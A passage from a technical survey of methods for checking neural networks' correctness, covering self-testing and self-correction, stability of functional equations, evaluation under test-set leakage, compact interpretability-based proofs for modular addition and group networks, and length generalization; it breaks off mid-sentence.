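A network that multiplies by 4 when it should multiply by 3 passes the linearity test every time. Checking that f(1) = 3 isn't enough to fix this, because the network might be right at 1 and follow a different rule elsewhere. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's solution, which adds a neighbor test that checks whether f(z + 1) = f(z) + 3 for a random z. The network that multiplies by 4 fails this test at every z. Each test can catch faults that the other misses, and passing both shows that a network computes 3x on most inputs.

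Trained networks usually make some errors, so a useful test has to tolerate a few. Warmbrand gives constants for testing a program that multiplies two numbers modulo R. With 95% confidence, the combined test passes any program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs and fails any that is wrong on at least 1/16. A program with an error rate between those limits may pass or fail. The test takes about 5,050 linearity trials and 140 neighbor trials.

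For ordinary integers, the sum of two n-bit numbers may not fit in n bits. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, handle this for a program that multiplies by a known constant b. When the sum reaches 2ⁿ, their tester subtracts 2ⁿ from it and adds b·2ⁿ, computed by shifting the digits of b, to the program's output for the reduced sum. The tester catches, with probability at least 3/4, a program that is wrong on an eighth of inputs, using 96 checks on pairs that add up to 2ⁿ and about 709 on random splits of random numbers.

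The tester must do some arithmetic, but that arithmetic should be simpler than the task under test. As Magniez points out in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, checking the linearity equation takes only additions, whereas computing a linear function takes a multiplication. The method is less attractive for a network that adds, because the tester would itself need a reliable adder.

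### From most inputs to every input

The votes in Coppersmith's proof also give a way to correct the network's errors. Suppose a network computes x → cx modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and is wrong on 2% of the inputs, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ of them. To find cx for a particular x, we pick a random r and calculate

f(x + r) − f(r).

If the network's answers at x + r and r are both right, subtracting the second from the first gives c(x + r) − cr = cx. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, so each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. This estimate of cx is therefore wrong at most 4% of the time, even if the network always gives the wrong answer at x itself.

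The most common of 15 independent estimates can be wrong only if at least eight of them are wrong, which has a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. This holds for every x, however the wrong answers are distributed over the domain.

The guarantee applies to the corrected procedure, which runs the network 30 times, does some subtraction and takes a vote. The network on its own is still wrong on 2% of inputs. The guarantee also depends on that 2% figure, which has to come from a test.

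If we draw 61 values of r and use the same ones for every x, the procedure will almost certainly be correct on all inputs. The chance of a wrong majority at any given x is about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁷. There are 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, so the chance that these values give a wrong majority for at least one of them is less than one in 100 million. The proof doesn't require trying every input, which would be infeasible.

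Self-correction works especially well on rare failures with a pattern, such as the Neural GPU's trouble with 2 × 2 when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Warmbrand describes a corrector for multiplication that never asks for such a product. With N = 10¹⁰⁰, it splits x at random into x₁ + x₂ − cN and y into y₁ + y₂ − dN, where c and d are 0 or 1, and uses

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ − cyN − dxN − cdN².

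The network computes the four products on the right, each of two random numbers. The rest takes only addition, subtraction and shifting digits. If the network gets fewer than 1% of such products wrong, each estimate is wrong less than 4% of the time, and the majority answer from 15 estimates is again wrong less than once in ten million. Each answer then takes 60 multiplications, four for each of the 15 estimates.

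A function is randomly self-reducible if we can calculate its value at any input from its values at random inputs. Polynomials over a finite field have this property when their degree is not too high. For a polynomial of degree 2,

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Estimating a value of a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 queries. If each answer is wrong 2% of the time, the simple bound on the estimate's probability of error reaches 50% at d = 24, and a majority vote over repeated estimates loses its guarantee.

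### Equations between real numbers

A real-valued network rounds its outputs, so the tester has to allow a tolerance β:

|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ β.

Suppose f(x + y) is within β of f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. In 1941, Donald Hyers answered a question from Stanisław Ulam about whether such a function must be close to a linear one. Setting y = x shows that f(2x)/2 is within β/2 of f(x). In the same way, f(4x)/4 is within β/4 of f(2x)/2, and so on. These differences add up to at most β, so f(2ᵐx)/2ᵐ approaches a limit T(x) that is within β of f(x). T satisfies the equation T(x + y) = T(x) + T(y) exactly, because dividing by 2ᵐ reduces the tolerance to β/2ᵐ, which approaches 0 as m grows. An equation is called stable if every function that nearly satisfies it is close to one that satisfies it exactly.

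A tester can't keep doubling the input of a network with a limited input range, and random checks don't show that the inequality holds everywhere. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld solved both problems for linear functions, polynomials and functions that obey addition formulas. Magniez explains that such proofs first show that a function that passes most random checks is close, on most inputs, to one that approximately satisfies the equation everywhere. This step uses the median of the votes because approximate votes rarely coincide. The second step, stability, shows that an exact solution lies near that second function.

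The constants are large. One theorem of Kiwi and colleagues implies that if at most one in 6,400 random pairs of integers between −4n and 4n violates a fixed tolerance β, then some linear function is within 34β of the program on at least 99% of the integers between −n and n. The tester has to query the program on a range eight times as wide as the one the guarantee covers, so a network that is accurate only on its training range could fail the test even if it is good enough for its users.

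In floating-point arithmetic, errors usually grow with the size of the numbers. Kiwi and colleagues allow a tolerance proportional to |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ for any p below 1. Stability fails at p = 1. For example, the function x log₂(|x| + 1) violates the linearity equation by at most a fixed multiple of |x| + |y|, but its ratio to x grows from about 10 at x = 1,000 to about 20 at x = 1,000,000, so no line through the origin stays close to it. Magniez avoided this problem by changing the equation. The tester multiplies x by a power of 2 that brings it close to the top of the range, then checks whether f(2ᵏx + y) = 2ᵏf(x) + f(y) within the tolerance, which requires the function's values at small inputs to be consistent with its values at large ones.

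Cosine needs a different argument. Jung's *Trigonometric Functional Equations* (2011) surveys a property of d'Alembert's equation called superstability, which means that a function satisfying the equation to within a constant, for all real x and y, is either bounded or an exact solution. Any network that imitates cosine is bounded, so superstability alone doesn't show that the network is close to cosine.

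With known values near zero, the equation becomes much more useful. Setting y = x and using f(0) = 1 gives f(2x) = 2f(x)² − 1. Suppose a network's error is at most η at x, and it satisfies this doubling equation to within β. Its error at 2x is then at most

4η + 2η² + β.

The polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 gives cosine to within 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ between 0 and 0.1, so the tester needs no other source of answers. Six doublings extend the range to 6.4, slightly more than a full period. If η is 10⁻⁸ on the starting interval and β is 10⁻⁷ throughout, the error stays below 0.0002 up to 6.4. Random checks can't prove that either bound holds for every x, but interval arithmetic might.

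Self-correction also works for a network that outputs both cosine and sine. The addition formula gives

cos x = cos(x + r) cos r + sin(x + r) sin r.

We draw r uniformly from 0 to 2π and reduce x + r to the same interval. If both outputs are within ε of their true values on 98% of inputs, the right-hand side is within 2√2·ε + 2ε² of cos x for at least 96% of draws. At every x, the median of 15 estimates then falls outside this margin with probability below 10⁻⁷. Taking the median would therefore remove the error caused by a narrow spike between test points. Typical answers may get slightly worse, since the margin is nearly three times ε.

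### Searching for equations automatically

Until recently, experts derived these reductions by hand. In *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026) built a program called Bitween that looks for them. It evaluates a function at x, r, x + r, x − r and xr for random x and r, and forms products of up to two or three of the results. It then uses linear regression to find an equation with few terms, rounds the coefficients to simple fractions and tries to prove the equation with computer algebra.

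The researchers tested Bitween on 80 functions used in science and machine learning. It found reductions for 43 of them. One was for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which had no known reduction before:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Bitween found it from 15 random samples. In another version, a language model proposes other inputs to query and uses Bitween's regression and proof tools. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, this version found reductions for 64 of the 80 functions, or 80%. One example is f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)) for e^(x²), which the fixed set of queries can't express. Without the tools, the same model found reductions for 64% of the functions.

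Of the 133 equations the regression version returned, 46 failed the automatic proof. Some of these may be true, since the algebra software can fail to simplify a valid identity. The language model returned 172 unproved equations without the tools and 26 with them, although it proposed far more equations in total with the tools. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that no reduction exists.

A proved equation doesn't always work well for correcting a network's outputs. At x = 1 and r = 10, the numerator of the sigmoid formula is about −0.000045 and the denominator about −0.000062, so an error of 0.001 in the network's outputs would make the result meaningless. The error bound for self-correction also requires each query to be uniformly distributed over the domain. Adding a random r achieves this modulo p or on a circle, but not on the interval from −10 to 10 that Erata and colleagues sampled,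 because x + r can fall outside it.

### When the network may have seen the test

Self-correction can also help when the test questions were in the training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when an evaluator can estimate a network's true error rate using only its outputs on a random sample of questions paired with correct answers. The developer may have used the whole sample in training.

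An evaluator can reliably estimate a network's accuracy from sampled questions only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all of the probability. Two networks can both answer every sampled question correctly while one is right on every other input and the other is wrong on all of them. The evaluator can't tell them apart, so any estimate must be off for at least one of them by at least half the probability of the unseen inputs. A sample of 10,000 random pairs of numbers with up to ten digits leaves nearly all of the probability unseen, so the estimate can be wrong by about 50 percentage points.

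If k inputs account for nearly all the probability, a large enough sample contains most of them. Memorized answers are then no longer a problem, because users will nearly always ask about those k inputs. Talwar proves that the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to k. Addition modulo 113 is an easy case. Talwar also cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 10,000 words made up nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a moderate number of words might be enough to evaluate a system that reads English aloud.

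For other distributions, the evaluator needs to query the network on new inputs but doesn't need the right answers to them. Suppose the target is 3x modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, and a network has memorized the right answers to a public test of 10,000 inputs but computes 4x everywhere else. It gets a perfect score on the test. It also passes nearly every random linearity check, because it matches a linear function, 4x, on almost every input. Talwar uses the same kind of example to show that a perfect score and closeness to the right family of functions are not enough.

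A self-corrector can show that this network has learned the wrong function. If 5 is one of the test inputs, the network answers 15, but f(5 + r) − f(r) is 20 for almost every r. The evaluator compares this corrected value, 20, with the known answer, 15, and finds the mismatch. For linear functions modulo a prime, one known answer at a nonzero input is enough, even if the network has memorized it, because two different linear functions agree only at 0.

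Talwar generalizes this to any family of functions that has a suitable self-corrector. The evaluator runs the corrector on labeled inputs to check whether the corrected function matches the known answers, then uses fresh unlabeled inputs to estimate how often the network differs from the corrected function. The method applies, for example, to parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of bits in some chosen set are 1. For d-bit inputs, the number of labeled examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d, even though there are 2ᵈ possible inputs. The method still works if a small share of the labels are wrong, although researchers believe that learning a parity function from such labels is computationally hard.

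These guarantees assume that the target belongs to the family and that the inputs follow a distribution the corrector can handle. Few of the tasks people give language models come with such an equation. Talwar sees a loose resemblance in the existing practice of shuffling a multiple-choice question's options to see whether the model still picks the same answer.

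## Proving correctness from the weights

Self-correction and linearity tests use only the network's inputs and outputs, but a researcher who has the trained network can also read its weights. If the researcher can work out from the weights how the network computes its answers, that explanation might lead to a proof that covers every input and takes less computation to check than running the network on all of them. Addition modulo a prime is the best-studied case.

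### Addition as rotation

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines in the weights of a small transformer trained on modular addition. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm that Nanda's group inferred. Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called a frequency.

1. The network turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on the unit circle, and b into (cos wb, sin wb).
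2. It combines the two points by the angle-addition identities:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is 1 when c is the correct sum modulo p and lower for every other c. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because adding p to an angle's multiplier only adds full turns.

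Take p = 5 and k = 1, so each unit is a turn of 72°. For 3 + 4, the angles 216° and 288° add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, or two units. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The gap between the best and second-best scores is about 0.69, and it is the same for all 25 pairs.

With a larger modulus, the neighbors of the right answer score almost as high as it does. Modulo 59, a single frequency leaves a gap of only 0.0057 between the right answer and the runner-up. Trained networks add up the scores from several frequencies, usually between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). This widens the gap because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Yip and colleagues studied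 a network with the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 modulo 59. With equal weights, the right answer scores 4 and the runner-up 1.89, a gap of 2.11.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a variant in 2023, which they called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, and a later layer doubles that angle. The scores become

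|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right answer still scores highest, but the scores shrink when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their average is then close to the center. With p = 5 and k = 1, the gap for 0 + 2 falls from 0.69 to 0.21.

### The margin argument

A trained network follows such formulas only approximately. Let s(c) be the ideal score of answer c, f(c) the network's actual score, and g the gap between the best and second-best ideal scores. If |f(c) − s(c)| is less than g/2 for every c, then the right answer c* beats every other answer c:

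f(c*) > s(c*) − g/2 ≥ s(c) + g/2 > f(c).

For the clock with p = 5, half the gap is about 0.345. If all 125 of a network's scores (five for each of the 25 pairs) are within 0.34 of the ideal ones, the right answer always scores at least 0.66 and every other answer at most 0.65, so the network is correct on the whole domain.

Measuring all 125 errors requires running the network on every input, which settles the question without any theory. To save work, the proof has to bound the errors from the weights. Suppose the error in each score is the sum of a term that depends on a and c and a term that depends on b and c. The largest possible error is then at most the largest term of the first kind plus the largest of the second. Modulo 113, this means computing 25,538 terms instead of 1,442,897 scores. But the two largest terms may never occur in the same sum, so the bound may be higher than any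 actual error.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this trade-off into a general method. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. A verifier takes the weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over the whole domain. Its designers must prove that this bound holds for any weights. The record of the verifier's run on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run measures the proof's length.

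A verifier can give every network a lower bound of 0% accuracy, which is always valid and requires no computation. It can also run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof. A good explanation of the network should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

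These networks use attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the inputs. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so even when the other three inputs are all one less than the largest, the largest gets 53% of the weight. The networks then copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four inputs are that small in only about 0.014% of cases.

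The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that use this explanation to different degrees. One relies on the fact that attention averages its inputs. It certifies the input 20, 50, 31, 40 by checking only sequences that end in 40, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 20 or 31. If the network is right on all of those, it is right on the original input. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and bound the resulting error.

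| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a looser way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate another part of the network, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

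The proof of the 95.3% accuracy bound is about four million times shorter than running every input. It leaves some 790,000 inputs undecided, although the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average. If the verifier listed the undecided inputs, a tester could run the network on those alone, using about a twentieth of the computation needed to run them all. Only a bound of 100% would prove universal correctness, and most of these networks could not have met it because they got some inputs wrong.

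At a fixed length, the bound also tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so the bound could be used to measure how good an explanation is.

### Networks that combine permutations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use networks trained on group operations to illustrate why interpretability needed such a measure. Two research teams had published explanations of the same kind of network that both looked valid but contradicted each other, and the field had no systematic way to choose between them.

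Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proposed a third explanation and wrote verifiers to compare it with one of the earlier two. Their main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. For each of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, the network has to work out the result of doing one after the other.

The verifier uses the explanation to build an ideal version of the network. It then applies the margin argument to each pair, comparing the ideal network's gap with a bound on how far the trained network's scores can be from the ideal ones. The clock formula shows why this can take less computation than running the network on every pair. Its scores depend only on a + b − c, so every pair has the same gap, and the gap needs to be calculated for only one pair. The ideal group network has the same kind of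 symmetry, so the verifier has to run it only once.

Running every pair took 2.20 seconds per network on average, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The difference should grow for larger groups, because the verifier's time grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For one plotted network, it certified all 14,400 pairs, which proves that the network is correct on every input, ignoring rounding errors.

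However, the guarantee was 0% for about half the networks, even though average accuracy was 100%. Many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Excluding the networks that departed from it raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. The verifier based on the earlier explanation gave 0% for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, since a partly correct explanation can also give a useless bound if the verifier's assumptions about everything the explanation leaves open are too pessimistic.

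### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

The early accounts of modular addition described what went into the network's ReLU layer and what came out, but they didn't explain the step between and relied on trying every input to check it. Yip and colleagues looked for an explanation in pizza networks, where the layer has to double an angle.

They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and shifts its angle by some amount φ. The shift in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ, and the shifts of different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum over the neurons is therefore close to an integral. With u = w(a + b)/2,

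∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from the factor ⅔.

The error of such an approximation depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve can be, so a verifier can use the weights to bound the error for all a, b and c at once. For the four frequencies of the main network, the guaranteed error bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%.

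These limits show that the integral accounts for part of what the layer does, but they are too loose to prove that the answers are right. As shares of the integral's largest value, they range from 0.31 to 0.45 and add up to 1.41 over the four frequencies. A proof would need that total to be less than half the gap, which is only 1.06 with equal weights. Running a network on all 3,481 pairs does prove that its answers are right, and Yip and colleagues had trained their networks until every pair was correct.

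### Correct answers and the algorithm behind them

A valid verifier checks everything it uses against the weights, so its guarantee holds even if the explanation of how the network works is false. A false explanation should only make the guarantee weaker. Proving that the network's answers are right therefore doesn't by itself show that it uses the algorithm in question. But a short proof from the weights with a tight bound is strong evidence that it does, since a wrong explanation would rarely produce one.

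A network's output scores can be misleading about which algorithm it uses. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, which should have been a pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the scores and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to the layer's two components by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from the |x| part, and the clock formula 85%. The neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score in just those cases where the pizza scores are small, so the total scores look like those of a clock network.

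*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a similar warning. When artificial scores are generated from either the clock or the pizza formula, the other formula still explains 81% of their variation. A better check is to compare the right answer's score across input pairs with the same difference a − b. In a pizza network, that score depends mainly on the difference, so it varies little among such pairs. In a clock network, it varies almost as much among them as it does across all pairs.

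Researchers also test an explanation by changing a quantity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this method in general form. For example, if part of a network stores the angle for a, replacing it with the angle for 7 should change the answer to 7 + b. A failed prediction is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one may be only weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions from one of the earlier group studies on a network for which that study's explanation could not be true, and the results still supported the explanation.

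### Small errors in the worst case

The part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover stops these proofs from scaling up. Suppose that each of 100 neurons adds an unexplained error of up to 0.01 to a score. Errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, well below the 0.345 that the clock with p = 5 can tolerate. But a proof must allow for all 100 errors having the same sign and adding up to 1, unless it rules that case out.

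Depth makes the problem worse, as it does for interval arithmetic. If each layer can at most double the existing error and then adds a new error of 0.001, the error bound after ten layers is about 1.02.

In the one-layer networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the matrix that sets the attention weights is very close to a simple approximation, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. But this matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers approximated each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

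Work from 2026 has automated parts of the method without removing this obstacle. Gross and colleagues wrote their verifiers by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe activity in many layers as a combination of a few features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds are meaningful within a single layer of neurons but useless for the whole model.

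Researchers often interpret a language model by replacing part of it with a simpler network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a bound on how much the replacement can differ from the original part when words in a given sentence change to synonyms. Retraining one replacement network for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cut this bound by about 90%. The guarantee covers only one layer at a time and only inputs near the chosen sentences, because verification tools can't yet handle the full model.

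Proof-checking software doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify theorems about what a one-layer architecture can compute, but these theorems don't establish what any particular trained network does.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that guarantees for large networks are unworkable. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC proposed estimating the unexplained errors instead of bounding them. The estimate assumes that errors are unrelated unless someone has found a connection, much as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much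 closer to the true accuracy than the proofs were. However, new evidence of structure can overturn an estimate but not a proof.

Even this weaker goal is hard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers have so far failed to understand a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

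The smallest network in ARC's case study, with ten parameters, does the same task for two real numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC found that its output is piecewise linear and that errors occur only in a thin wedge next to the line x₀ = x₁, where two weights that should cancel differ by about one part in 2,000. This predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The analysis also led to a corrected set of weights, for which the two scores simplify to x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ for all real inputs, so in exact arithmetic the network is right whenever the two numbers differ. This proof covers an infinite domain, but it applies to a ten-parameter network whose weights were corrected by hand.

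ARC has since concentrated on estimating averages. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights by tracking the approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These networks were untrained, with random weights. In June 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve the method on such networks. An accurate estimate of a trained network's error rate would replace a random test with less computation, but like a random test, it could not rule out that the network fails on some input.

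## Rules for inputs of any length

A tester can check all 12,769 sums modulo 113, but not the infinitely many sums of ordinary whole numbers. Any test leaves out longer numbers, so a claim about all whole-number sums needs an argument that doesn't check them one by one.

The usual argument is induction, which proves a statement for a starting case and then proves that it carries over from each case to the next. The school method of addition works through the columns from right to left. In each column, it adds the two digits and the incoming carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries 1 if the result is 10 or more. After k columns, this equation should hold:

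(last k digits of a) + (last k digits of b) = (digits written so far) + carry · 10ᵏ.

For k = 0, every term is zero, so the equation holds. If it holds after k columns and the method handles the next column correctly, it also holds after k + 1 columns. It therefore holds after every column, for numbers of any length.

The proof uses only 200 facts about single columns, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. A network that gets these right can add numbers of any length if it treats every column the same way. Testing short sums can't show that it does, because a network might count the columns it has processed and change its behavior after the twentieth.

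### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem an exact form with a function he called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) recounts Kripke's argument. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and you now calculate that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that your past sums fit another function, quus, equally well, and that 68 quus 57 is 5. The sceptic concludes that nothing in your past use of the word "plus" shows that you meant addition.

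Kripke asked what a word means. For a trained network, part of the puzzle is easy to settle, since anyone can run it on 68 + 57 and see whether the answer is 125. But if the largest number in a test is a million, a quus that departs from addition only above a million still passes, and so do infinitely many other functions. The false sine function worked the same way, but it needed a polynomial of high degree, whereas a quus needs little more than a way to tell large numbers from small ones.

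### A quus that training produced

He and Wu (2027) trained networks that turned out to compute a function of this kind (*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, preprint, November 2026). Each network has a controller with 256 units, which receives one symbol per step, and a memory with three "clocks", counters that return to zero after 2,310 readings. At each step, the controller moves the clocks forward or back by up to two readings, or resets them, and stores a short record of the moment. It can then retrieve the latest record stored when a clock showed a given reading. The controller never receives the readings themselves.

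To reverse a string, for example, the controller moves a clock forward for each symbol it receives and back for each symbol it outputs. At each output step, it retrieves a record that holds the symbol to output. The clock's reading grows with the length of the string, but the controller handles only eight situations, which differ in whether it is receiving or outputting, the current symbol, and the symbol it retrieved. All eight occur in strings of length 2.

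He and Wu use this to explain when a finite amount of training data can fix a rule. They call a position or a count a coordinate, because longer inputs give it new values. If a network's answers can depend on a coordinate, then for any training length some other network of the same kind gives the same answers up to that length and different ones beyond it. A check of whether two readings match has the same two possible results at every length. A controller that has finitely many states and depends only on such checks faces finitely many situations, so it can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule first fails at some length. If N is the largest of these lengths, a controller that is right on every input up to length N is right on every input its memory can hold.

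The proof shows that N exists but doesn't calculate it, and N can be large when the controller has more states than the correct procedure needs. If the correct procedure needs k states and the controller has 10k, the controller can use the extra states to count the input symbols, follow the correct procedure up to length 8, and give wrong answers from length 9 onward.

Inputs up to a certain length are enough to take the correct procedure through every situation it will ever meet. For binary addition, He and Wu estimated this length at 9 symbols by running a reference version of the procedure on random inputs, so the figure itself rests on sampling. A controller that follows the correct procedure step by step on all inputs up to this length will also be right on longer ones. Correct answers on the shorter inputs don't guarantee this, because the controller may have reached them in another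 way.

In the binary addition experiment, the researchers trained three networks at each of several maximum lengths, where length is the total number of symbols in a problem. They then tested the networks on problems of 41 to 500 symbols and on 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers.

| Longest training problem | Correct output symbols, lengths 41–500 | 100-bit sums entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 72.2–83.2% | 0% |
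| 20 symbols | 97.5–99.1% | 99.2–100% |
| 40 symbols | 98.9–99.8% | 70.7–100% |

The networks trained on problems of up to 10 symbols matched addition at those lengths. On the 100-bit sums, their error rate was 4% to 11% for the four lowest bits but rose to between 37% and 49% after the first twenty, compared with 50% for guessing. They departed from addition gradually, unlike Kripke's quus, which does so at a sharp threshold. Without the stored records, the networks got only 27% to 41% of the symbols right even on short problems, so they had not simply memorized short sums in the controller.

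Training on up to 20 symbols nearly removed the fault. Longer training examples didn't always help, though, since one of the networks trained on up to 40 symbols got only 70.7% of the 100-bit sums entirely right.

The theorem assumes a finite number of controller states, but the trained controllers have continuous states that noise during training pushes toward a few values, so the theorem doesn't prove that any of these networks is correct. The clocks also limit the memory. Beyond their range, a reversal network retrieves the wrong symbol, so its output is right only half the time at those positions. Larger clocks extend the range without retraining. With clocks of about 1.06 million readings, reversal networks trained on at most five symbols made no errors when each reversed a random string of a million symbols.

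He and Wu also detected dependence on position using short inputs. They gave some controllers the step number as an extra input, then shifted it by a constant. For networks trained on modular arithmetic, the shift with the largest effect changed 33% to 55% of the answers on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and these networks scored only 29% to 67% at length 500. For reversal, duplication and a stack task, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and all the networks answered every sampled input of length 500 correctly. The test gives direct evidence about whether a network treats every column alike, but it covers only the coordinates that the tester knows how to shift.

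### Recursion with a finite check

A network's design can also guarantee that its treatment of a column doesn't depend on how many columns came before it. Cai, Shin and Song used this in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) to prove that a trained network adds numbers of any length correctly.

They started from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that carries out a procedure by calling small subprograms. For addition, it receives the digits at its current position and the name of the current subprogram, and outputs the next subprogram to call. It learns from execution traces, which list the correct calls in order. In the original version, the main addition program loops over all the columns. The network's hidden state, the numbers it keeps from one step to the next, carries over between columns, so a long sum can produce hidden states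 that no short sum does.

Cai and colleagues rewrote the traces so that the program adds one column, moves left and then calls itself. Each call starts with the hidden state at zero and runs for a fixed number of steps. Whatever the length of the numbers, the network therefore meets only finitely many sequences of inputs within a call. The researchers worked out the set V of all such sequences and checked that

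M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

where M(i) is the network's next step and P(i) is the correct one.

The method combines an exhaustive check of a single call with induction over the calls. For addition, 20,181 problems cover V, assuming that the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros. This is about the expected size, since two neighboring columns and an incoming carry have 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 combinations. The network passed every check after training on only 200 traces of sums with up to three digits.

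An ordinary length test would not have distinguished the two versions. The version without recursion was also right at every length the researchers tried, up to 5,000 digits, but they had no proof of its correctness. When they reduced the training data to five one-digit sums, only the recursive version could add long numbers made up of the same columns.

The proof depends on V being complete, which the researchers had to work out from the structure of the program. They note that the method becomes infeasible when each step has too many possible inputs, as with images of handwritten digits. The training traces also spelled out the recursion, so the network didn't discover it on its own.

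### Learning from visible actions

Papazov and colleagues object that such traces reveal the program's structure as well as its actions. The traces in *Differentiable Exact Learning* show only what an observer could see of someone working on squared paper: the symbol in the current square, the symbol written there and the direction of the next move. They don't show the expert's internal state, such as whether it is carrying a 1. They still give far more information than a list of sums and answers, because they include every written step.

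The network is a controller that moves over an unlimited grid. If x is the symbol in the current square and h the hidden state, then

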